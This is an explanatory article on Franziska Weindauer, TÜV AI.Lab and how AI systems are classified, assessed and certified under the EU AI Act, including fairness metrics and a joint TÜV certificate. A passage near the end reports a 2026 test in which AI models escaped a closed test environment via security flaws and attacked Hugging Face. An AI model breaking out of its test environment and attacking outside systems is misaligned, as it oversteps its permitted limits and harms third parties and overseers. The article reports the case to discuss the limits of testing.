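# Franziska Weindauer, TÜV AI.Lab and the case for testing AI in Europe

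## Weindauer, TÜV AI.Lab and the European rules on AI testing

Franziska Weindauer is the managing director of TÜV AI.Lab, a Berlin company that develops ways to test whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems comply with European law. Five German testing companies own the lab, and all of them carry the name TÜV, which most Germans associate with the inspection their cars must pass every two years.

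The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Providers of certain AI systems, meaning the firms that develop them or sell them under their own name, must show before the sale that the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The requirements are broad, and legislators left details such as how accurate a tool for reading X-rays must be, on which patients' data and by which measure, largely to technical standards and testers. A testing company's interpretation of the Act is therefore unusually important, because what its staff accept as proof may settle what the law means for a given product.

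### A career in digital policy

Weindauer worked in politics before she moved into AI testing. She advised a member of the European Parliament, led the policy team at Bitkom, the German digital industry association, and then became a senior adviser on digital policy in the Federal Chancellery, the German chancellor's office. From there she went to TÜV AI.Lab. Her biographies at MIT Sloan Management Review, at AIDAQ, a summit that Bitkom runs, and in TÜV NORD Akademie's *KI-Konferenz 2024* (2024) agree on all of this. They share so much wording that they probably come from one text from her own office, though Bitkom at least would know who had led its policy team.

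Weindauer has degrees in European studies from universities in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Turkey, and the biographies mention no training in engineering or computer science. She can speak from her own work about what the law requires of companies and how politicians arrived at it. When she discusses test methods, she speaks for a team that includes an AI solution architect, Leonie Löbenberg, and an AI certification manager, Alexander von Janowski.

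None of the three biographies gives the date of her appointment as managing director. She took up the post no earlier than October 2023, when the lab's owners founded the company, and no later than TÜV NORD Akademie's conference on 21 November 2024, where the speakers' list gave her that title. She had most likely been appointed by 19 September 2024, when she and von Janowski gave a joint talk to medium-sized firms. The slides from that talk are Weindauer and von Janowski (2024), *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* ("Testing and certifying AI in practice").

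### The lab and its owners

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. TÜV companies test products by thinking of what could go wrong and making it happen. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026), an article for the weekly *Die Zeit*, describes testers who throw hailstones at solar panels, expose batteries to extreme heat and drive over electric cars' charging cables to see how much crushing they can withstand. The larger companies work worldwide. TÜV Nord, for example, has more than 14,000 employees and is active in around 100 countries, according to heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs*.

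TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Nord, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture in October 2023. The TÜV-Verband, the trade association that lobbies for the TÜV companies, had already referred to a "TÜV AI Lab" in its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), written evidence to the German parliament from September 2022. That lab was to identify the technical and regulatory demands of AI and follow the development of standards for testing safety-critical systems. The programme of an online discussion in February 2023, klicksafe's *TÜV MeetUp* (2023), lists Dirk Schlesinger, chief digital officer of TÜV SÜD, as its head at the time. The joint venture appears to have taken over the lab's work and given it its own legal form and staff.

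On the website of EUSAIR, a European project in which it is a partner, the lab says it aims to "translate the regulatory requirements for AI into practice" and to "make Europe a hotspot for safe and trustworthy AI" (*TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*). The first aim involves four kinds of work.

One of the lab's tasks is to write measurable criteria so that a tester can say whether a system meets a legal requirement. The lab also develops the test methods, but testing AI differs from testing a product such as a charging cable. Weindauer and von Janowski told their audience in 2024 that nobody can calculate a failure probability for an AI model, that testers have few statistics from past cases, and that many areas lack established methods or metrics. Developers also change their systems often, and some systems keep learning after release, so test results can quickly go out of date. The two speakers conclude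 in their slides that certification procedures need rethinking.

The third kind of work is on standards. Besides its part in EUSAIR, the lab belongs to a group drafting a voluntary minimum quality standard for AI under the German initiative MISSION KI. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists the consultancy PwC Germany and the engineering association VDE among the other members. Lastly, the lab helps firms that face the new rules. For instance, it built the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool that sorts AI systems into the law's risk classes. TÜV SÜD (2025) offers the tool on its own site.

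The TÜV companies, not the lab, issue certificates, and they compete with one another for this business. TÜV SÜD has introduced a test mark for AI systems that no law requires anyone to test, and TÜV NORD's *Artificial intelligence* page advertises voluntary certification and training courses. The lab's owners have also kept their own AI specialists. Speakers at TÜV NORD Akademie's 2024 conference included two people who research and test AI at TÜV Informationstechnik, an IT company in the same group, so heise online overstated the case when it reported that TÜV Nord had pooled all of its AI expertise in the Berlin lab. The lab is more like a shared development department, whose criteria and methods the owners can use on customers' products.

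### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act regulates uses of AI more than the technology itself, and its duties grow with the risk of the use. Weindauer and von Janowski presented it as a scheme of four classes:

- prohibited systems, such as social scoring;
- high-risk systems, such as software for personnel decisions, which carry heavy duties;
- systems with limited risk, such as chatbots, whose providers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI;
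- systems with minimal risk, such as an assistant that polishes a text, which carry no duties.

General-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, fall under a separate set of rules. Military uses and research lie outside the Act altogether.

Only the high-risk class requires a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe two routes into this class. They work at the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that checks whether testing organisations are competent, but write in their own name.

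The first route runs through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law already requires a test by an outside body. Those laws cover machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things. The testing condition excludes many systems. For example, an AI-based toy that needed no outside test before the Act does not become high-risk because of the AI in it. The TÜV-Verband objected to this gap in 2022, when the law was still a draft. Jacobs and colleagues similarly criticise the final law, arguing that it does not take enough account of the risks specific to AI because it borrows its classification from older product rules.

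The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones its high-risk duties, has since narrowed this route further. It restricts the term "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies, even inside a regulated product.

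The second route depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. In most of these areas, a bad decision more often deprives someone of a right or an opportunity than injures them. A system in one of these areas can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished.

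### Who carries out the assessment

A conformity assessment can take two basic forms. In the first, which the Act calls internal control, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) sets out the three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that the system's design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

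In the second form, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. A notified body is an independent testing organisation that a member state has designated for such work under EU law, and the TÜV companies are natural candidates. TÜV SÜD tells its customers that after either procedure, the manufacturer declares conformity and attaches the CE mark on its own responsibility.

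Article 43 sets out which form applies. The European Commission's *Article 43* page has the original 2024 wording, with a notice that the Digital Omnibus has since amended it. The division of labour described below follows the original wording.

| Type of AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
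| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider alone |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product prescribes, as a rule a notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars and aircraft | Nobody yet, as far as the AI Act's requirements go |

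The scheme relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give anyone who follows them a presumption of compliance once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. A provider of a biometric system may assess it itself only if it has applied these standards or common specifications, a substitute that the Commission can issue. The standards are late, as acknowledged in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus. While neither the standards nor a substitute exists, the Act requires a notified body to assess every high-risk biometric system. Private testers still do not get all of this work, because a state supervisory authority acts as the notified body for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

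The drafters wanted to spare manufacturers of Section A products two separate procedures. A medical device containing AI, for example, goes through the usual assessment for medical devices, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies that already test such devices may also check the AI if the authorities have confirmed that they meet certain of the Act's conditions for notified bodies. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside test if it has applied all the relevant standards. For a product containing AI, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

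The public knows the TÜV best for cars, but cars fall under Section B, for which Jacobs and colleagues find no applicable assessment procedure under the AI Act. Weindauer and von Janowski told their audience in 2024 to expect separate legal acts for the Section B sectors between 2025 and 2027.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment if someone substantially modifies it, unless the change comes from the system continuing to learn within limits that the provider set and documented beforehand. In 2022, the TÜV-Verband fought to keep this rule when a draft from the Czech presidency of the EU Council would have deleted it.

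### What the owners stand to gain

The association did not win its larger demand, which was for a notified body to test every high-risk system before sale. It had called a provider's own declaration inadequate. The Act leaves seven of the eight areas in Annex III to self-assessment, so software that ranks job applicants, grades exams or scores borrowers can reach the market without outside review. This sharply limits the work that the law itself brings the TÜV companies.

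The lab's owners earn their money by testing, so they can gain revenue whenever the law requires an outside body, rather than the provider, to test a type of AI system. They also lobby on the matter. Since June 2024, the German parliament's lobby register has included TÜV Rheinland's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), whose stated goal is a workable reading of the Act with the highest possible level of protection, above all for high-risk systems in fields such as medicine and transport.

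In its evidence to parliament, the TÜV-Verband argued for outside tests on the grounds that notified bodies have no stake in the result, that manufacturers often lack the skill or equipment for a full test, and that EU law has long required such tests for risky products such as lifts and medical devices. The first argument is the weakest. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the use of private testers because they have contracts with the providers whose systems they judge. The association replies that the state accredits and supervises them. The second argument relies on the experience of the association's own members. The third is legally sound, but the precedent comes from physical safety, and it is less clear that a body with long experience of testing lifts can tell whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Weindauer and von Janowski's own list of missing methods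 and metrics suggests that this was still unsettled in 2024.

Under Article 43, the Commission can extend outside testing to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new act of parliament, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. Unless it does so, outside testing of hiring and credit systems remains voluntary for providers. The TÜV organisations planned to offer a joint certificate for this voluntary market from the end of 2026, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*.

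## Preparing companies for the AI Act, 2024 to 2025

### What held companies back

In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to address the risks of AI. Weindauer did not think so. She said most organisations still behaved "like a rabbit caught in headlights". They knew that something was coming but did not know how to use AI systems, let alone how to deal with the risks. The main reasons she gave were a lack of knowledge and qualified staff, and a lack of frameworks and guidelines from people who know the field.

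Her answer is undated, but the year, 2024, can be inferred from MIT Sloan Management Review's article about the panel, *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*. The article refers to a report from "last year" that BCG (2023) presented in June 2023.

Weindauer was among the 62% of panellists who disagreed or strongly disagreed that organisations were doing enough, but the panellists differed over the reasons. Her answer implies that the main obstacle for firms is not knowing how to act, in which case training and clear guidelines should help. Tshilidzi Marwala, a United Nations under-secretary-general, argued instead that firms have a stronger incentive to maximise profit through AI than to address its risks. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that the fear of missing out often dominates. If Marwala and Chesterman are right, better guidelines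 will do little for firms that would rather not follow them. Weindauer also had a stake in her diagnosis, because TÜV AI.Lab writes such guidelines.

An October 2024 survey by her former employer, Bitkom, gives her some support. In it, 69% of German firms said they needed help with the AI Act (Bitkom, 2024). Legal uncertainty hindered the use of AI at 40% of all firms and at 68% of those already using it, so practical experience had evidently not solved the problem. But these figures concern the law and the use of AI, and firms can be both confused about the law and short of incentives. Bitkom also had an online tool and a guide to the Act to promote, which it released on the same day as the survey.

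A year later, smaller firms were still struggling to work out which rules applied to a given use and how to show compliance, according to *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper that draws on interviews. The difficulties were worst where the AI Act overlaps with other EU law, such as that on medical devices, machinery or financial services.

### Classifying a hiring tool

On 19 September 2024, Weindauer and Alexander von Janowski held a session for medium-sized firms at DIN, the German standards body, on which rules apply and how to show compliance. The agenda started with an introduction to the Act and an open discussion, followed by an exercise in classifying AI systems and a part on the technical testing of fairness requirements.

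Weindauer and von Janowski presented the Act as a product law. It follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual pattern for product rules. A firm's duties depend on its role, such as providing an AI system or only using one. The speakers' timetable had the high-risk duties under Annex III starting in August 2026, which left a firm selling hiring software just under two years to prepare. The Digital Omnibus has since moved that date.

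For the exercise, the speakers offered a decision tree, which they labeled a simple heuristic that omits some exceptions. Software that scores job applicants is a good case to run through the tree, because the speakers' own example of a high-risk system was personnel software.

The tree covers only systems that the Act allows, so providers must first check that their system isn't banned. Software that recognises employees' emotions at work would fail this check, but a tool that scores written applications should pass.

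The provider then checks whether the tool's area of use appears in Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers employment, but the slides' list of its areas has only seven entries and omits employment. A participant who relied on that list alone could have concluded that the tool carried transparency duties at most.

The next question is whether the system merely assists. This seems to be shorthand for the Act's exceptions from the high-risk class, which the slides set out separately. The exceptions cover systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve finished work or do preparatory work for an assessment. They also cover systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns, provided these systems do not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.

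A program that sorts applications by language would probably qualify as merely assisting the recruiter. A program that scores them is harder to classify. Its provider could argue that a score only prepares the recruiter's decision, but a recruiter who looks at just the twenty best scores has left the decision about everyone else to the software. The tree offers no criterion for such cases, and the classification matters because a system that merely assists avoids all the high-risk duties.

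If the provider of the hiring tool accepts that the tool does more than assist, the last question is which of the two annexes covers it. Under Annex III, the tool is high-risk, and the provider has heavy duties, including an internal assessment. The provider must carry out that assessment itself, but it does not yet know how to tell whether the tool is good enough.

### Testing the tool for fairness

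That judgement can be difficult, for example when it concerns fairness. In an illustration with invented figures, not taken from the slides, a hiring tool processes 100 male and 100 female applicants and selects 40 men and 28 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected by the tool | 40 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 35 |
| Share of suitable applicants selected | 80% | 80% |

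The simplest test compares the selection rates, which are 40% for men and 28% for women. The gap is 12 percentage points, and the ratio is 28 / 40 = 0.70, so a woman's chance of selection is 70% of a man's. Whether the tool passes depends on the limit someone sets. It fails if the ratio must be at least 0.80 but passes if the rule allows a gap of up to 15 points, so two testers using different rules could both measure it correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

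They could also disagree about what to measure. If 50 of the men and 35 of the women are suitable for the job, and everyone the tool selects is suitable, then the tool finds 80% of the suitable people in each group, as the last two rows of the table show. By this measure, it treats the groups equally. An employer might prefer this measure because it takes qualifications into account. A critic could reply that somebody had to decide who was suitable, perhaps from past hiring decisions that were unfair to women.

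A gap can also arise by chance. Even if the tool selected 34% of each group on average, a gap of at least 12 points in either direction would appear a little less than one time in ten in samples of this size. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A usable rule therefore needs a measure, a limit and a minimum sample size.

The AI Act sets no numerical limit of this kind. In *Standardizing fairness-evaluation procedures*, a paper on credit checks for small personal loans, Genovesi, Mönig and colleagues argue that auditors struggle to reach a verdict because there are many fairness indicators and no standard criteria for choosing among them in a given field. Two of the paper's authors worked at DIN. The paper's argument is a more specific version of Weindauer's complaint about missing frameworks. The complaint seems right here, because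 a well-staffed and well-meaning provider could calculate every figure in the table and still not know whether its tool complied.

On 25 September 2024, six days after the DIN session, Weindauer discussed the Act's implementation with speakers from Allianz, Bosch and BCG at Bitkom's AI summit in Berlin, according to Bitkom's *Panel* (2024). A year later she gave a 20-minute masterclass on AI conformity and quality in Europe, listed in the programme as Bitkom's *Assessing AI* (2025). The programme entries give the topics and speakers but not what she said.

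### The AI Act Risk Navigator

The lab's AI Act Risk Navigator is an online tool for classifying AI systems and models under the Act. Users answer multiple-choice questions, accompanied by explanations and references to the relevant passages of the law. The tool then gives them a risk class and the corresponding requirements. TÜV SÜD, which advertised its own branded version in September 2025, says the tool is meant to be highly accurate on the law yet usable by people without much legal expertise.

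The same company calls the result initial guidance that does not replace a legal evaluation. The Navigator cannot certify anything, because it works from the user's description and nobody examines the system. If the provider of the hiring tool describes its scores as mere preparation for a recruiter's decision, it may get a milder result than a supervisory authority would accept. Even a correct classification would not show that the tool treats applicants fairly. A wrong one can lead the provider to breach the high-risk duties, which carries fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

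The free tool also helps the lab's owners reach customers. TÜV SÜD's announcement also lists the company's training courses, risk assessments and certifications. In another text that recommends the Navigator, TÜV SÜD writes that a notified body must verify the conformity of AI products and applications in the higher risk classes. This is true of many medical devices, but for most of Annex III, providers assess their own systems. A firm with a hiring tool could wrongly conclude that the law requires it to pay for an outside test.

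Firms could also get a first classification from tools outside the TÜV companies. Besides Bitkom's tool, they could use a free "compliance compass" from the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency presented it in July 2025 as a quick way to check whether the Act applies to a system, whether transparency duties arise, and whether the system could count as high-risk or prohibited (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). By the autumn of 2025, German firms had at least three free tools for finding out which rules applied, but less help with the harder question of how to show compliance.

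### Work on shared standards

The lab took up that question in two joint projects. One is EUSAIR, which deals with regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. According to EUSAIR, the lab contributes to operational requirements and compliance standards, and the people involved are Weindauer, von Janowski and two colleagues.

Much more is known about the results of the other project, MISSION KI, which began work on quality standards in November 2023, weeks after the lab was founded. *MISSION KI* (2023), the launch announcement by acatech, the national academy that ran the initiative, names the lab as one of six partners who were to develop standards and a voluntary German quality label for AI based on them. The government provided 32 million euros for the whole initiative, which also included two AI centres and work on data sharing.

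The partners presented their standard in Berlin on 26 November 2025, together with an online testing portal. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) names TÜV AI.Lab as one of the developers and describes the standard as especially helpful for start-ups and smaller firms. VDE no longer mentions a label in the announcement. The standard covers only systems below the high-risk threshold, so it could be used for a shop's chatbot but not for the hiring tool.

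A firm that applies the standard starts by describing its system and what it is for. It then works out how much protection the use requires in each of six areas: data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and cybersecurity. Reliability matters for every use, but other needs vary. Software that distributes electricity, for example, needs little attention to discrimination but a good deal to transparency, because operators and authorities must be able to understand its decisions.

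The firm then breaks each area down into criteria, indicators and finally "observables", which an assessor can check and grade from A to D. The required grade depends on the need for protection, and a high need requires an A. The system passes if it reaches the required level throughout. The result applies only to the version assessed, and it lapses if the system's purpose changes, someone modifies the system significantly, or outside conditions change too much.

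This partly provides the kind of framework that Weindauer had found missing in 2024. It sets out which points a firm should examine, what evidence to collect and how strict to be. But a pass means less than the letter grades might suggest. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a pass indicates that the documented measures appear appropriate to the need for protection, and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The standard therefore checks whether a firm has taken sensible precautions more than it measures how safe or fair the firm's system is.

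Firms can also assess themselves, since outside validation is optional, so the result depends on the firm's honesty and skill. The TÜV-Verband had called self-declaration inadequate for high-risk systems, but this scheme covers low-risk ones, so the lab's part in it does not contradict the association's position. There is little evidence yet of how the standard works in practice. The OECD's entry has no use cases, although VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) shows that VDE was offering help with such evaluations by February 2026.

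## Delayed rules and a voluntary TÜV certificate, November 2025 to November 2026

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, the first of which were to apply from August 2026. The proposal became the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the law on 29 June, less than five weeks before the first duties were due to begin.

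### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for systems in the Annex III areas, such as hiring and credit, now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, that contain high-risk AI have until August 2028, a year later than planned.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) explain the delay. The standards meant to give providers technical solutions were late, and member states had been slow to set up supervision and conformity assessment. As a result, compliance was costing more than expected. This is plausible. Without a standard, the provider of a hiring tool has to decide for itself how to measure fairness, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. A manufacturer that needs a notified body cannot hire one until a national authority has designated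 one. The lawmakers had come to agree with Weindauer, who complained of missing frameworks in 2024.

They also write that the changes should not lower the level of protection the Act aims for. That may hold in the long run, but until December 2027 providers can sell hiring tools without the assessment the Act prescribes. In the meantime, only older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, protect applicants.

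Other changes took effect without such a delay, and one of them makes fairness testing easier. A tester can compare how a hiring tool treats men and women by knowing only the applicants' sex, but comparing ethnic groups, or people with and without a disability, requires data that EU law protects especially strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to firms that only use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, where it is strictly necessary.

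A second change requires firms only to take measures to promote their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas the Act had required them to ensure that staff knew enough. The lawmakers argue that a strict duty did not suit every firm and burdened small ones in particular. But Weindauer had named a lack of knowledge as one of the main obstacles, and firms that know too little now face less legal pressure to learn more.

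The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements for products such as medical devices and lifts if older laws on those products protect people equally well. This could spare manufacturers duplicate work. It should matter less to the TÜV companies, which already test many of these products under those laws.

### Positions on the delay

The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, welcomed the delay. Some of its members would otherwise have had to comply in August 2026 without finished standards.

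The TÜV-Verband had lobbied for outside tests of all high-risk systems, and TÜV Rheinland for a workable but protective reading of the Act. A delay does not strictly conflict with these aims, since the law is hardly workable while its standards are missing, but a long period in which nobody has to test anything does.

The lab's owners may also lose business because of the delay. If the duties had begun in August 2026 while standards were still missing, providers of biometric systems would generally have had to pay for an outside test. If the standards are ready by December 2027, many of these providers will be able to assess themselves.

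### The joint certificate

With the legal duties more than a year away, the TÜV organisations turned to companies that might pay for voluntary testing. On 7 September 2026, the TÜV-Verband announced a joint certification programme meant to give companies solid evidence to show customers and business partners. Pilot partners were already trying it, and it was due to be available from the end of 2026.

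The heads of the TÜV organisations launched the programme on 26 November at the TÜV AICon, a conference in Berlin. By then the start date had moved, and regular operation will begin in 2027, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The announcement doesn't give a month, so the delay could be minimal if operation begins in January.

TÜV AI.Lab developed the test procedures, as Hesse (2026) writes in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, an article for the technology site mobiFlip. The programme has three modules, which companies can choose separately.

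| Module | What the testers examine |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements, for systems outside the high-risk class |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a specific use, and how the provider limits them, by means of documents and on-site inspections |
| AI Assurance | In addition, selected properties of the system itself, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs |

How much evidence a company must supply depends on the use and its risks. The hiring tool from the DIN exercise, for example, could not get the AI Core Check if it counts as high-risk. For AI Risk Coverage, its provider would have to identify risks, such as the tool ranking older applicants too low, and show how it addresses them. The testers would read the documentation and visit the firm. They could find that the provider checks the tool's scores every month and has trained someone to step in, but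 has never measured how the tool treats older applicants.

AI Assurance would go further. Testers might submit the same application twice, the second time with a spelling mistake or an unusual layout, and see whether the score changed. This is closer to how the TÜV companies test solar panels and charging cables. But the testers examine only selected properties, and Hesse's one example is robustness, so even this certificate might not cover fairness.

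A buyer of a product with a "TÜV certificate for AI" therefore needs to know which module the testers applied and, for AI Assurance, which properties they tested. Hesse similarly writes that a certificate must show what the testers checked and that it cannot guarantee error-free AI.

Three organisations took part in the pilots: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police, and CoPilot Pflege, whose name suggests an assistant for nursing care. Law enforcement is one of the Annex III areas, so the police system may fall under the high-risk duties from December 2027, depending on what it does. A voluntary certificate would not replace the conformity assessment, though much of the evidence could probably serve for both.

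The TÜV-Verband calls the pilots a success. Hesse's report of the launch does not mention which systems the partners submitted, whether any failed a test, or what the partners had to change. It says that experience from the pilots will still be used to finalise the criteria. The TÜV organisations thus announced regular operation before finishing the criteria, and it is hard to judge how demanding the certificate will be until those are final.

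### Competing TÜV marks

Several TÜV companies already sell something similar to the joint programme. TÜV AUSTRIA, which has no share in the Berlin lab, runs a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI with the Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research centre. On 17 September 2026, ten days after the German announcement, TRUSTIFAI advertised that companies could already have their systems certified under its own TRUSTED AI scheme, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026).

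TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) also made its scheme public earlier, presenting a white paper and an audit catalogue in September 2025, a year before the German organisations announced theirs. The catalogue covers secure software development, guidelines on ethics and data protection, and "functional trustworthiness", which roughly means that a machine-learning system does its job reliably.

TÜV Saarland, another company that is not among the lab's owners, has a seal for tested AI applications. Its requirements, published as *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), draw on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The testers first check that the product is an AI system and that the Act does not prohibit what it does. They then look at matters such as transparency.

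Even TÜV SÜD, one of the lab's owners, has its own certification mark for low-risk AI systems. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* names two early uses: software that runs automatic sliding doors to reduce a building's energy loss, and driverless vehicles that move goods within a company's premises. The mark seems to overlap with the AI Core Check, which is also for systems below the high-risk threshold.

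Competition could benefit customers if it leads to better tests or lower prices, but providers may also pick whichever scheme is easiest to pass. Most consumers will not know that "TÜV" on an AI product can refer to different criteria. A joint programme could reduce this confusion, but only if its owners give up their separate marks or explain how the marks differ.

### Whether certificates increase the use of AI

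The TÜV-Verband promoted the programme by claiming that trust is becoming a success factor for AI. The argument is that people hesitate to use AI because they do not trust it, and that certified AI would spread faster because an independent test would give them a reason to trust it.

In September, the association supported this by citing survey findings that 79% of Germans feared incalculable risks from AI and that only 53% of those who use AI trusted its answers to be correct. The 79% figure was already a year old. In November, the association published a new survey, for which the polling company forsa questioned a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 16 and over online. *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026* (Neiss, 2026) reports the results with those of earlier years.

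| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used or tried AI | 53% | 65% | 81% |
| See risks in AI that cannot currently be assessed | no figure given | 79% | 90% |

These numbers fit poorly with the argument, because worry about AI did not stop people from trying it. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who see such risks rose by 11 points, and the share who have used AI rose by 16. With about 1,000 respondents, the sampling error is roughly three points at most, so chance is unlikely to explain these increases. Among people aged 65 and over, use rose from 35% to 61% in a year.

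Part of the explanation may be the wording. Neiss reports that respondents "see" risks that cannot be assessed, but the association's September release had changed "see" to "fear". Someone can think that AI has unknown risks, as many experts do, and still use it to write a letter. The answers were even starker in a survey Bitkom published in *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026). Almost half feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and 92% wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems, yet a majority saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk.

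The association's most direct evidence for its product is a survey in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they would most trust to check the safety of AI, 55% named independent testing organisations and 6% named the manufacturers. This suggests that people would welcome certificates and would rather get them from a TÜV company than from the provider. But respondents could call a seal important without having to choose between a certified chatbot and a better or cheaper one without a certificate.

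They also preferred compulsory tests to voluntary ones. According to Neiss, 94% favoured mandatory independent tests before anyone uses high-risk systems, and 91% wanted new tests after major changes or updates. The survey therefore supports the association's old demand for a stricter law more than the voluntary programme.

In the survey, 61% of AI users said they had avoided certain services or functions because of data protection concerns. This suggests that distrust affects which services people use and what they use them for, more than whether they use AI at all. However, the figure relies on what people remember and are willing to admit, and 30% of users had also given an AI personal or confidential information. A certificate could influence these choices, but it would have to address data protection, which does not appear in Hesse's description of the three modules.

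Firms have not waited for certificates either. In KPMG's *AI is transforming the German economy faster than expected* (2026), 98% of the companies surveyed had at least an initial AI strategy, up from 31% in 2024. A strategy may exist only on paper, and KPMG earns money by advising firms on AI, so the figure probably overstates adoption. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms need independent tests before adopting AI.

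It is more plausible that a certificate could help the person who signs a contract for a hospital or a police force, since these institutions have to justify what they buy. Researchers could test this by comparing how often public buyers choose certified and uncertified products of similar quality, or by offering the same product with and without the certificate. The surveys measure attitudes, so they cannot replace such a comparison.

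More trust is also not obviously a good thing. AI systems make mistakes, and users who doubt their answers may be right. A certificate is useful if it helps people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, but it would do harm if it only made users less careful, even if it increased the use of AI.

### The difficulty of certifying AI

All this assumes that a TÜV company can find out whether an AI system is reliable. Thomas Veitinger raised doubts about this for general readers in *Wie gut KI ist*, a September 2026 article in the Schwarzwälder Bote on why certification is difficult and whether ChatGPT and similar products will ever get a TÜV sticker.

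Aleksandra Sowa thinks AI needs robust tests, and she explains part of the difficulty in *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), in the German Informatics Society's Das Informatik-Magazin. Companies have been able to sell models they could not explain, and often even the best scientists do not understand how these models work, sometimes years after their release.

Sowa's main example is a performance test from July 2026. New OpenAI models found unknown security flaws in the closed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sowa thinks the models did what their makers had built them to do, and that an examiner would have to conclude that they exceeded expectations. A test can show that a system is very good at its task without revealing the danger, if the testers have not asked what else the system might do to complete it.

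The TÜV side's answer is to test a system in a particular use rather than promise to certify AI in general. In *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published by "manage it", TÜV-Verband managing director Joachim Bühler says that people who use AI in a factory or rely on it for advice about nursing care must know what the system can do under those conditions and where its limits are.

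This is a reasonable answer to the point about understanding, because testers do not need to know why a model works to measure how often it fails. Suppose they give a system 300 tasks and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 tasks without a mistake.

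The calculation works only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, so the specific use matters a lot, and the method is most convincing for narrow systems. In a factory where a camera checks the same metal part under the same lamp all day, testers can collect realistic cases fairly easily. Advice on nursing care is harder to test because a worried relative can ask almost anything, phrase it in any way, and leave out the most important detail. A system might answer all 300 test questions correctly and still fail on a kind of question that nobody thought to include.

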